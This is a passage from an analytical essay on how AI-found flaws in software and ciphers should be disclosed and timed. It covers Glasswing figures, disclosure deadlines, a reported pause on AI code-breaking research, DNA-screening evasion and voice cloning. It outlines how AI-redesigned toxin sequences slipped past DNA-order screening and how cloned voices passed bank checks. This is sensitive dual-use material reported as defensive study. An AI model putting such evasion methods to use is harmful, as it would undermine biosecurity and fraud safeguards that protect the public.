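| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had not been through outside review. Only about one in eight had led to a patch.

Critics put the number of patches even lower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why this count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's total of 629. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", while the total includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. Cornelißen also points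 out that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Those partners reported far better results, so the public count probably understates Glasswing's usefulness.

It is harder to tell whether the project prevented attacks. VulnCheck linked 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. At the usual rate of 1.4 per cent, they would have used about six. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also produce a low figure if owners installed patches before attackers could use the flaws. The numbers are small enough that the difference could also be chance.

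### Shorter deadlines or longer ones?

AI strengthens the case for shorter deadlines by making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Two groups that run similar models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, much as two teams using different companies' models both found ways to attack HAWK. Poireault reports that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, or 23 per cent, were duplicates. VulnCheck takes these as evidence that other people are finding the flaws first, although Anthropic may have found some of the flaws twice itself.

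If half of all flaws had a second finder within 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean about 25 days of attacks per flaw, compared with 2.5 at the higher of the 2017 rates. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between software makers, users and a hacker, similarly concludes that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for new ones cheaply. An update reveals a flaw that the hacker might never have found if searching is expensive, but would probably have found anyway if AI makes searching cheap.

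Maintainers, however, need more time because they are receiving more reports. Anthropic reported in May that some had asked it to slow down because they could not design patches fast enough. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company now considers a project's existing workload when deciding whom to contact. This reduces the burden on maintainers but lengthens the total wait. In May, 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and anyone with a similar model could have found them in the meantime.

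Many reports also turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had published 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. On 26 October, according to Cornelißen, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because its volunteers could not keep up with the number of reports from all sources. Anyone who finds such a flaw must now describe it in public, which in effect sets a disclosure deadline of zero days.

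A single deadline therefore suits the present situation poorly. A large company that can patch in a week does not need 90 days, and every extra day gives a second finder more time to discover the flaw. A volunteer with 40 reports may need longer for the minor ones and help with the serious ones. Deadlines that depend on severity would suit both, but only if the severity ratings are reliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

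### Is a head start worth only what defenders can do with it?

A head start has little value if nobody uses it. If maintainers fix c flaws a day, a head start of H days lets them fix c × H flaws, up to the total number of flaws. Doubling the number they can fix each day is worth as much as doubling the head start.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of c. By 22 May the company had reported 1,596 open-source flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would patch about 290 of them, or 7 per cent, in another 90 days.

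This somewhat overstates the problem, since some reports are mistaken or duplicates and patches always come after reports. But there is still a bottleneck. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and the security experts Todd consulted for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* made a similar point about repairs.

Defenders with more staff did much better with the same kind of model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used another Anthropic model to search their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Paying people to help those volunteers may therefore protect more users than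 giving the volunteers a few more months. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort by a software company.

Which flaws a team patches matters as well as how many, and choosing well can help more than a longer head start. If attackers use only 1.4 per cent of flaws, a team that can fix 5 per cent could prevent nearly all the harm by fixing the right ones. The team cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will use, but it can start with those an attacker could use over the internet without a password.

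Owners can also protect themselves without a patch. In 2017 a hospital that could not update its scanners could have blocked Windows file-sharing between them and the rest of its network. Arora, Telang and Xu found that when some users have workarounds, the best deadline is shorter, because publication lets those users act at once. They also found that workarounds can make matters worse overall, because the earlier publication harms users who have none.

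Defenders' capacity to patch also depends on the warning they receive. Operators whom Durumeric and colleagues had contacted patched more often than those not yet contacted, although both groups had comparable staff and the same patch. A head start is worth more when someone tells each owner which machine is vulnerable and what to do about it.

The claim is roughly right if capacity includes the ability to choose which flaws to fix first, find affected machines and work around machines that nobody can patch, but not if it means only the number of engineers. The NHS trusts that WannaCry hit could have installed the March patch with the staff they had, though replacing their oldest machines would have taken much longer.

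### Where patches and ciphers differ

The largest difference between patching software and replacing a cipher is how long each takes. A typical patch does most of its work within a month. Nearly three-quarters of the servers that were still unpatched two days after Heartbleed's disclosure were patched within that time. But a month is less than 1 per cent of a ten-year migration, so a warning about a cipher has to come years ahead to make a comparable difference. In the earlier example, two years' notice and a doubled pace of migration cut the exposure of live systems by about four-fifths.

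An owner can also install most patches without coordinating with anyone, since a patched web server still works with every browser. Delays in patching therefore come mostly from owners who haven't acted. When ciphers need replacing, many owners are waiting for standards, for suppliers, or for the other end of the connection to be upgraded. Publicity and direct warnings help when owners have neglected to act, but not when the product they need doesn't exist yet.

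A flaw in a cipher is also harder to report privately. OpenSSL's developers could write the Heartbleed patch while only a few people knew of the flaw. Replacing an elliptic curve involves thousands of organisations, so the companies that withheld their cryptographic findings in 2026 still had to issue a public warning. A 90-day deadline would also make little sense for such a weakness, because no single company could meet it by working harder.

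A cipher migration eventually ends, but developers keep writing new code, and some of it has flaws. Defenders who clear this year's backlog will face another next year unless AI also catches flaws before release.

Both problems affect devices that nobody updates. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices, that let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have released a patch, but Anthropic notes that billions of devices use it. A device whose owner never installs the patch will accept forged certificates for as long as it is in use, even if its cipher is secure.

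## Should developers time capabilities around migrations?

Defenders can learn to respond faster to a dangerous capability. Developers and governments may also be able to change when it arrives, and differential development is the idea that they should try to do so.

### From nanotechnology to "d/acc"

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought that people would probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, even if it were banned. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Governments have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer. In nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before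 many independent powers had the weapons.

The order of two inventions is often an accident. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. Their approach requires that people can anticipate what a technology will do and change its timing relative to other technologies. They found that both are sometimes possible. The paper's original version added that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. Sandberg calls quantum-resistant encryption a clear example.

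Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that the pursuit of profit does not reliably steer it well. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate paid for decades of research. He called his programme "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), he added that protective tools should not depend on "the good guys" being in charge. That condition is hard to meet in cryptography, because the agency best qualified to manage dangerous discoveries also works to break codes.

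Buterin took seriously the criticism from some AI safety researchers that speeding up defences would not be enough if dangerous AI was only a few years away. He preferred legal liability as a first step, but if that proved too weak, he would support building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He thought a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. On that view, a delay is worth having mainly if people treat it as an emergency.

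Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, questions whether anyone can sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also let that country strike first without fearing retaliation. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering as dangerous, while others see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change. In 2002 he also put surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, and many people now fear both. Nielsen wants a range of independent assessors to re-examine such judgements regularly, but he does not reject differential development.

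Encryption is another example of this reversal. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a danger and tried to limit its spread, but in 2026 it was urging everyone to install it.

### The argument and its four premises

The case for timing capabilities around migrations depends on four premises:

1. How much harm a capability does depends on when it arrives relative to a migration.
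2. Someone can identify the capability and the migration early enough to act.
3. Someone can change the order in which they happen.
4. Changing the order does not cost more than it saves.

In the exposure model, delaying an attack on the old system helps only if organisations keep migrating in the meantime. Nielsen's account of how industries become safer gives a reason to doubt that they would. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Customers could see the danger, so the industry had to respond. Safety improves much more slowly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread across many people. An eavesdropper who records a hospital's messages does this kind of harm, since the patients may never find out. A developer who postpones an alarming discovery may therefore remove one of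 the few pressures on the hospital to migrate.

An enforced deadline can supply that pressure instead, as it did for SHA-1, so the premise is fairly likely to hold for web browsers and US government systems. It is much less likely to hold for factory equipment, whose owners mostly have no deadline.

Developers can time a capability around a migration only if someone can identify both, and experts have missed the importance of discoveries in their own field. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and that American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. AI developers have been surprised too. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report that the leading companies told the NSA they were making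 much faster progress on breaking encryption than they had expected.

Cryptography is still one of the easier fields for predicting a technology's effects. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate these effects best when the risk comes from the technology's defining features, or when the technology improves gradually. An attack on a particular cipher has an obvious use, and standards bodies publish their migration dates years ahead. Developers can also test each new model for code-breaking ability before releasing it.

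Developers cannot know in advance which method a search will break, but delay helps only if it breaks the old one. On a podcast that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the related point that designers of new ciphers have to look for attacks on them, and those attacks can probably be applied to older ciphers as well. A developer may therefore know that a model is becoming good at breaking codes long before it knows whether to hurry or wait.

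**Someone can change the order.** Sandberg reviewed several centuries of attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found none that was completely effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and unobserved, have strong reasons to want it, or answer to many authorities. US restrictions on encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to copy and move.

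Restraint is harder still when many groups are involved. If any one group can cause a global harm by acting alone, each additional group makes it more likely that one will misjudge the risk and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If each group independently has a 90 per cent chance of correctly holding back, three groups will all hold back 73 per cent of the time, but twenty groups will do so only 12 per cent of the time.

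An imperfect restriction can still be useful. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. A migration also makes a limited delay more valuable, because the delay only has to last until most users have switched. The unilateralist's curse favours defence. If twenty organisations could pay for a protective technology and nineteen wrongly decide against it, the twentieth can still go ahead. Speeding up the defence is therefore usually an easier way to change the order than holding back the attack.

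**Changing the order does more good than harm.** Restrictions on research also hold back the people who would have used it well. US law has allowed the government to impose secrecy on patents since 1952. According to Sandberg, secrecy orders kept inventions out of public view, but they also reduced later invention and commercial use, even after the government had lifted them. In cryptography, restrictions could prevent searches like the one that found the flaw in HAWK before anyone relied on it.

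Disclosure can also do harm. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value after the December warnings, although nobody had publicly reported an attack.

The best reply is that a restriction can be narrow. A company that stops searching for weaknesses in encryption can still work on medicine, software and the rest of mathematics, so it gives up far less than it would under Buterin's general cut in computing power. Whether even a narrow restriction does more good than harm depends on how likely a discovery is to leak and how soon a rival would make it anyway.

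### Four ways to change the order

In the ten-year migration described earlier, a tenth of all systems switch each year. If an attack on the old system arrives without warning in year 5, and organisations then double their pace, the exposure is 0.625v. The table shows how much each of four policies would reduce it.

| Policy | Exposure | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625v | Nobody |
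| Delay the capability by one year | 0.4v | Every group that could find the attack |
| Migrate half as fast again from year 3 to year 5 | 0.4v | Organisations that have not finished migrating |
| Give defenders access one year before attackers | 0.4v | The developer, and defenders who can use the access |
| Search for the weakness in year 3 and warn everyone | 0.225v, if nothing leaks | One developer, and organisations that respond |

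In this example, a year's delay and a year's early access both leave 40 per cent of systems vulnerable when attackers arrive, but they have very different practical requirements.

Delay is the hardest option to arrange, because if three companies stop looking for an attack and a fourth does not, the attack arrives when the fourth finds it. But delay requires no extra action from the small organisations that are slowest to respond to warnings, provided they were already migrating.

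Faster migration is the most dependable policy because it protects against attackers nobody knows about, including an intelligence agency that found the weakness years ago, and doesn't require predicting when an attack will come. Governments can pay for it, require it in their own systems or change the incentives. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. His proposal is about security in general, but it would also give a water company a reason to replace old pump controllers.

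The policy backfires if the replacement fails. After two years at the faster pace, 60 per cent of systems would be using it in year 5 instead of 50 per cent, so a break then would cause an exposure of 1.2v instead of 1v. Hybrids reduce this danger, so a government that speeds up migration has more reason to recommend them.

Early access of the kind Project Glasswing offered suits software better than ciphers, which few organisations can replace on their own. For a cipher, early access mostly means warning the few organisations that can change many systems at once, such as browser makers. If the organisations with a year's early access run only half the systems, the exposure falls to about 0.51v instead of 0.4v.

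A developer that searches early for dangerous capabilities can give everyone more warning, and it does not need its rivals' permission. But the search also creates the dangerous knowledge sooner, and someone might steal it.

### The pause of late 2026

The US government chose a mixture of these policies in late 2026. It told organisations to migrate faster and reportedly asked the leading AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses.

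Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, traces news of the pause from a report in The Information about OpenAI, through the *New York Times* and Axios, to a Reuters story of 6 December. The Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources, who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to one of them, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

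The sources also said the NSA was considering three rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking discovery. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s.

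Clearances would be a particular problem for companies with researchers from all over the world. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It described its role as protecting the companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. As reported, the agency spoke about technology in general and did not say whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography research. Both accounts could therefore be true, because the companies may have stopped one line of work while continuing to build more capable models at full speed.

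The pause was not complete silence, either. Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, well after its research had reportedly stopped.

### What the dispute is about

Anthropic and OpenAI defended early searching in their joint statement of 5 December, arguing that people come to trust ciphers that survive repeated attempts to break them. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. But they had accepted limits on disclosure, and Altman said publicly that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed. The companies have an obvious interest both in defending their own research and in staying on good terms with the government.

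The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing down discovery itself, because she does not believe that national borders or a few laboratories can contain a mathematical discovery (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also hopes that AI will help establish the minimum effort needed to break a cipher, which would give users a firmer basis for choosing key sizes. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her position is common among cryptographers.

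Her line is harder to maintain than it looks. Searching for attacks with AI currently takes very capable models, which only a few companies have, so a government can realistically ask them to stop. Once a search succeeds, the result may fit in a short paper that a spy or disgruntled employee can smuggle out. By Sandberg's criteria, research is therefore easier to restrict than its results. Goldwasser also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent review. Research that continues in secret loses some of that benefit because fewer people can check it.

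Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the restrictions will fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some kinds of mathematics for decades and can largely do so here. Soghoian is right that the US government cannot keep the knowledge to itself permanently, but during a migration even a temporary monopoly could protect many people, and more the longer it lasts.

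Soghoian raises a separate problem that a longer monopoly would make worse. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and Wheatley quotes his complaint that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that sees a new attack first might be slow to warn defenders, as the NSA was with EternalBlue. The NSA seems to have acted faster in December 2026, since Axios reported that its public warning came sooner than the companies had expected.

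Buterin once asked his followers on three social media platforms whether, if a technology was too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather let one group monopolise it or delay it by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whichever group he named. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests why a pause might be more acceptable than giving the NSA permanent first access.

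Mowshowitz is ambivalent about the pause. He thinks it could gain anywhere from a few months to a year or two, which might be worthwhile if the consequences of a discovery were bad enough, and he supports letting the government decide. But he sees two large drawbacks. Defenders do not find out which systems are about to fail, so they cannot prepare well or persuade others to prepare. The pause also creates an overhang, a stock of discoveries that existing models could make quickly but have not yet been used to make.

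An overhang grows because developers keep improving their models for other purposes. Suppose 256-bit elliptic curves and RSA both have weaknesses, and finding the one in RSA takes another year of general progress after models can find the one in the curves. Developers who tested every new model would discover the RSA weakness about a year after the other. Organisations that had moved to RSA as a stopgap would then get a warning. If developers stop testing, those organisations learn of the danger only when someone else looks, and by then a better model may find both weaknesses, and others, within a few weeks.

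A pause also does not protect the models from theft. A company that has not made a discovery cannot have it stolen, but a spy who steals the model can use it to make the discovery. Mowshowitz notes that companies have put far more effort into general AI progress than into breaking encryption, so most of what a thief would want can still be stolen during a pause.

### How far behind the rivals are

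A pause by American companies is effective only until a rival's models catch up. Estimates of the gap vary by a factor of four. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz himself estimates about 12 months.

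Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October 2026, so the models that found its weaknesses probably existed by then. If rivals start from that date, the estimates imply very different outcomes for the migration.

| Lag | When rivals could match the October models | State of the migration, if current plans hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | January 2027 | Chrome still trusts authorities' P-256 keys |
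| 6–9 months | April to July 2027 | Chrome has stopped trusting them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have finished or nearly finished |
| 12 months | October 2027 | Cloudflare is about two months from its deadline |

None of these dates is late enough for most US government systems, let alone factory equipment.

The estimates are informed opinions about models in general, and the lag in code-breaking could be longer or shorter. People usually compare rivals with the best public models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries with unreleased ones, which suggests a longer lag. But the December announcements gave rivals a hint of where to look, which may shorten their search considerably.

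The risk also depends on whether a rival releases its model's weights. If a Chinese company reaches this level with a model it keeps private, Mowshowitz expects the Chinese government to use the attack quietly for espionage, because visible chaos on the internet would not serve its interests. If the model is open-weight, criminals could have it on the day of release.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is almost two-thirds of the company's lead in this research if rivals are 90 days behind, or about a sixth if they are a year behind.

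### Search or wait?

The exposure model can show what the choice depends on. Suppose that a developer could find a weakness in the old system in year 3 of the ten-year migration, and that rivals will find it in year 5 whatever the developer does.

As in the table of policies, the exposure is 0.225v if the developer searches and warns everyone, and 0.625v if it waits. But if someone steals the discovery in year 3, attackers can use it while 70 per cent of systems are still vulnerable, and the exposure is 1.225v.

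Let q be the chance of a leak. The expected exposure from searching is:

0.225v × (1 − q) + 1.225v × q = (0.225 + q) × v

If q, the chance of a leak, is below 0.4, this is less than 0.625v, so searching is better.

A shorter lead for the developer raises the threshold only slightly, from 45 per cent with a one-year lead to about 49 per cent with a three-month lead. It rises because a leak does less additional harm when rivals will soon have the capability anyway. But a short lead makes the decision less important, since three months' warning reduces the exposure by only about a tenth, from 0.625v to 0.56v.

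The assumption that rivals will arrive in year 5 regardless matters much more. A search could make them arrive sooner, for example because they learn from the public warning what to attack. If rivals would otherwise have taken until year 7, waiting also gives an exposure of 0.225v. Searching then has no advantage even if the secret never leaks, and any risk of a leak makes waiting better.

These figures also assume that defenders notice the attack at once. If a government uses it quietly, defenders have no reason to speed up their migration, so waiting becomes more dangerous. The table shows both cases. In each row, a search leads rivals to the capability in year 5 and gives defenders a warning in year 3.

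| Rivals' arrival without a search | Exposure from waiting, if defenders notice the attack | Search if the chance of a leak is below | Exposure from waiting, if nobody notices | Search if the chance of a leak is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.625v | 40% | 1.25v | 100% |
| Year 6 | 0.4v | 17.5% | 0.8v | 57.5% |
| Year 7 | 0.225v | 0% | 0.45v | 22.5% |

If rivals will develop the capability in year 5 and keep their attack secret, a warning is slightly better than secrecy, even if the discovery is certain to leak. After a public leak, everyone would at least know to hurry their migration.

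Nobody has published an estimate of q for these companies. The NSA says that foreign spies are targeting them, so q is not negligible, but 40 per cent would be a very high chance of losing one closely guarded result. Only the additional risk created by a search is relevant. If spies are likely to steal the model anyway, a pause removes only part of the danger. The calculation therefore favours the companies' position and Goldwasser's when rivals will soon make the discovery themselves. The case for waiting is strongest if a search would bring forward the rivals' discovery by a year or more, as it might if they learned most of what they know from American announcements.

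By December, however, the companies had already made one round of discoveries and the government had warned everyone. If organisations have doubled their pace and cannot go any faster, finding another attack on the same elliptic curves protects nobody and gives spies something else to steal. Further work on the old cryptographic methods is useful mainly where it would change what people do, for example by showing whether RSA is safe as a stopgap.

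The calculation is different for the replacement. Suppose nobody uses hybrids, the replacement has a flaw, and rivals will find it in year 5. If a developer finds the flaw in year 3, people stop adopting the replacement and begin the four-year repair two years before attackers arrive, so the exposure is 0.15v. If the discovery leaks immediately, the exposure is 0.6v. If nobody looks for the flaw before rivals find it, the exposure is 1v. Searching is better even if a leak is certain, because each year of waiting puts more people at risk.

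A pause that covered only the old methods would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered all AI research into cryptography. But as Altman points out, attacks on new ciphers can carry over to old ones, which makes research on the two hard to separate. Companies could still search for flaws in ML-KEM and the remaining signature candidates, and keep any result that also threatens the old methods secret until the government has warned the people who use them.

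## Whether the lessons hold outside encryption and software

The arrival date of an attack on encryption or software matters because of features that other fields may lack. Five conditions largely explain why timing mattered in the earlier cases, and each has failed to hold at least once.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A tested replacement exists | Web key agreement in 2026 | RSA in 2012 |
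| Adopting it removes the exposure | The Windows patch for EternalBlue | Secrets recorded before the switch |
| Someone can measure progress | Web traffic | Factory equipment |
| A few firms can move many users at once | Browser makers and SHA-1 | Bitcoin |
| Discoverers can warn defenders privately | HAWK's designers | The thousands of organisations that use elliptic curves |

If no replacement exists, or if people who adopt the replacement are still exposed, the vulnerable share never falls and delaying the attack only postpones the harm. The other conditions mostly affect how quickly the share falls. AI protein design and AI voice cloning meet these conditions to very different degrees.

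### Redesigned proteins and the software that checks DNA orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines the shape it folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A laboratory that wants to make a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Since about 2010, many of these companies have checked who the customer is and what the DNA would produce. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can write a very different sequence that should fold into the same shape as a known dangerous protein, and the software may miss it, much as a plagiarism checker that looks for copied sentences can miss a paraphrase.

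In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested this with ricin, a plant toxin. They used openly available tools to redesign it thousands of times on a computer, and nearly all the versions passed the checks at the DNA companies they approached. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that when Horvitz showed the results at a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told him he probably should not distribute the paper.

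The researchers borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a fix within two weeks. The team then spent months testing whether the fixes worked on proteins other than ricin. They generated more than 70,000 redesigned variants of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins and ran them through four screening tools. In about July 2024 they told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. A preprint omitting many details followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study in October 2025. Suppliers had about five months' notice before the first public account and 15 months' notice before the full one.

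Before the update, two of the four tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through, according to Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. The weakest flagged only about 23 per cent, judging by Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025). The makers of three tools then updated them. Average detection rose to 72 per cent, and the tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the share that still escaped at about 3 per cent. That figure presumably covers only the designs most likely to work, since an average of 72 per cent leaves 28 per cent undetected. Computer predictions suggested that many of the other missed designs would not fold like the original.

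Nobody made any of these proteins, so the study shows what the software could recognise but not which designs were dangerous. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may be unable to change a protein enough to evade the updated software without stopping the protein from working. The defenders may therefore have fixed the weakness before anyone could use it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier that took part, said that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

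Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the updated software would also recognise a redesigned gene ordered in pieces. They used 5,505 redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught whole. Two of the tools still performed well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. This is reassuring, but the test included only sequences that most of the tools had caught, so it reveals little about the designs that had escaped.

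The same researchers expect the software to fail if design tools learn to make working proteins that barely resemble any known one. Today's tools seem largely unable to do this. The natural replacement would predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with a list, but Wittmann and colleagues report that nobody has a version ready for use. The DNA companies that screen are therefore late in migrating to a defense against today's designs, and no defense against the next generation is ready for them to adopt.

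Delaying better design tools by slowing the research in general would give the screening companies more time, but it could also hold them back about as much as it holds back attackers. A model that can design a protein for a given purpose has to capture something about what proteins do, and a function-based screening tool has to capture the same thing. Letting screening companies use the best design tools before everyone else would avoid this problem.

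The patch also cannot bring back DNA that a supplier has already shipped, which is a form of retroactive exposure. But a supplier that has kept its records can run old orders through the new software and find out who bought something suspicious. Defenders lack this advantage in encryption, where a hospital cannot find out who recorded its traffic.

### Who has to screen

The new software has no effect at a company that doesn't screen orders, and some DNA sellers still don't. An attacker can choose the supplier, so the problem resembles that of MD5, where one careless certificate authority exposed every website. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened perfectly, they would stop four out of five malicious buyers who picked a supplier at random, but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of those.

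*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep outsiders from easily working out which suppliers might let an order through. This last goal makes progress harder to measure in public, because a list of DNA companies that fail to screen would help people trying to obtain dangerous sequences. Browser makers did not have this problem when tracking SHA-1, since they could publish the share of websites still using it without helping anyone attack them.

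Having the software is also not enough. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which nearly all the suppliers approached, including most of those in the industry group, filled orders they should have stopped.

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA orders that had relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October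 2027.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. This partly conflicts with Sentinel Bio's wish for uncertainty, though a supplier's absence from the list would not prove that it fails to screen.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that suppliers who serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap. The major US suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, because they currently compete with firms that do not pay for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand to develop their own rules, and suggests that foreign suppliers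 may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

Equipment is a problem here too. Laboratories can now make DNA on benchtop machines, and the new policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, which the requirement does not cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines, but does not require it. NIST also has much to do in a short time, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science*, the article's source, that NIST's funding was uncertain.

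The software makers needed two weeks for their first fix, whereas it will have taken about 17 years to turn a voluntary practice into an enforced one for part of one country's market.

### Voice cloning and telephone identity checks

Some banks identify customers on the telephone by comparing the caller's voice with stored measurements of the customer's. Voice-cloning software can now imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech.

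Journalists showed early on that a cloned voice could pass these checks. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice used a copy of his own voice, along with his date of birth, to get into his Lloyds Bank account. In 2024 a BBC reporter did much the same at Santander and Halifax. Both reporters were testing their own accounts, so they knew the other details a bank might ask for. Their tests didn't measure how often criminals were beating the checks.

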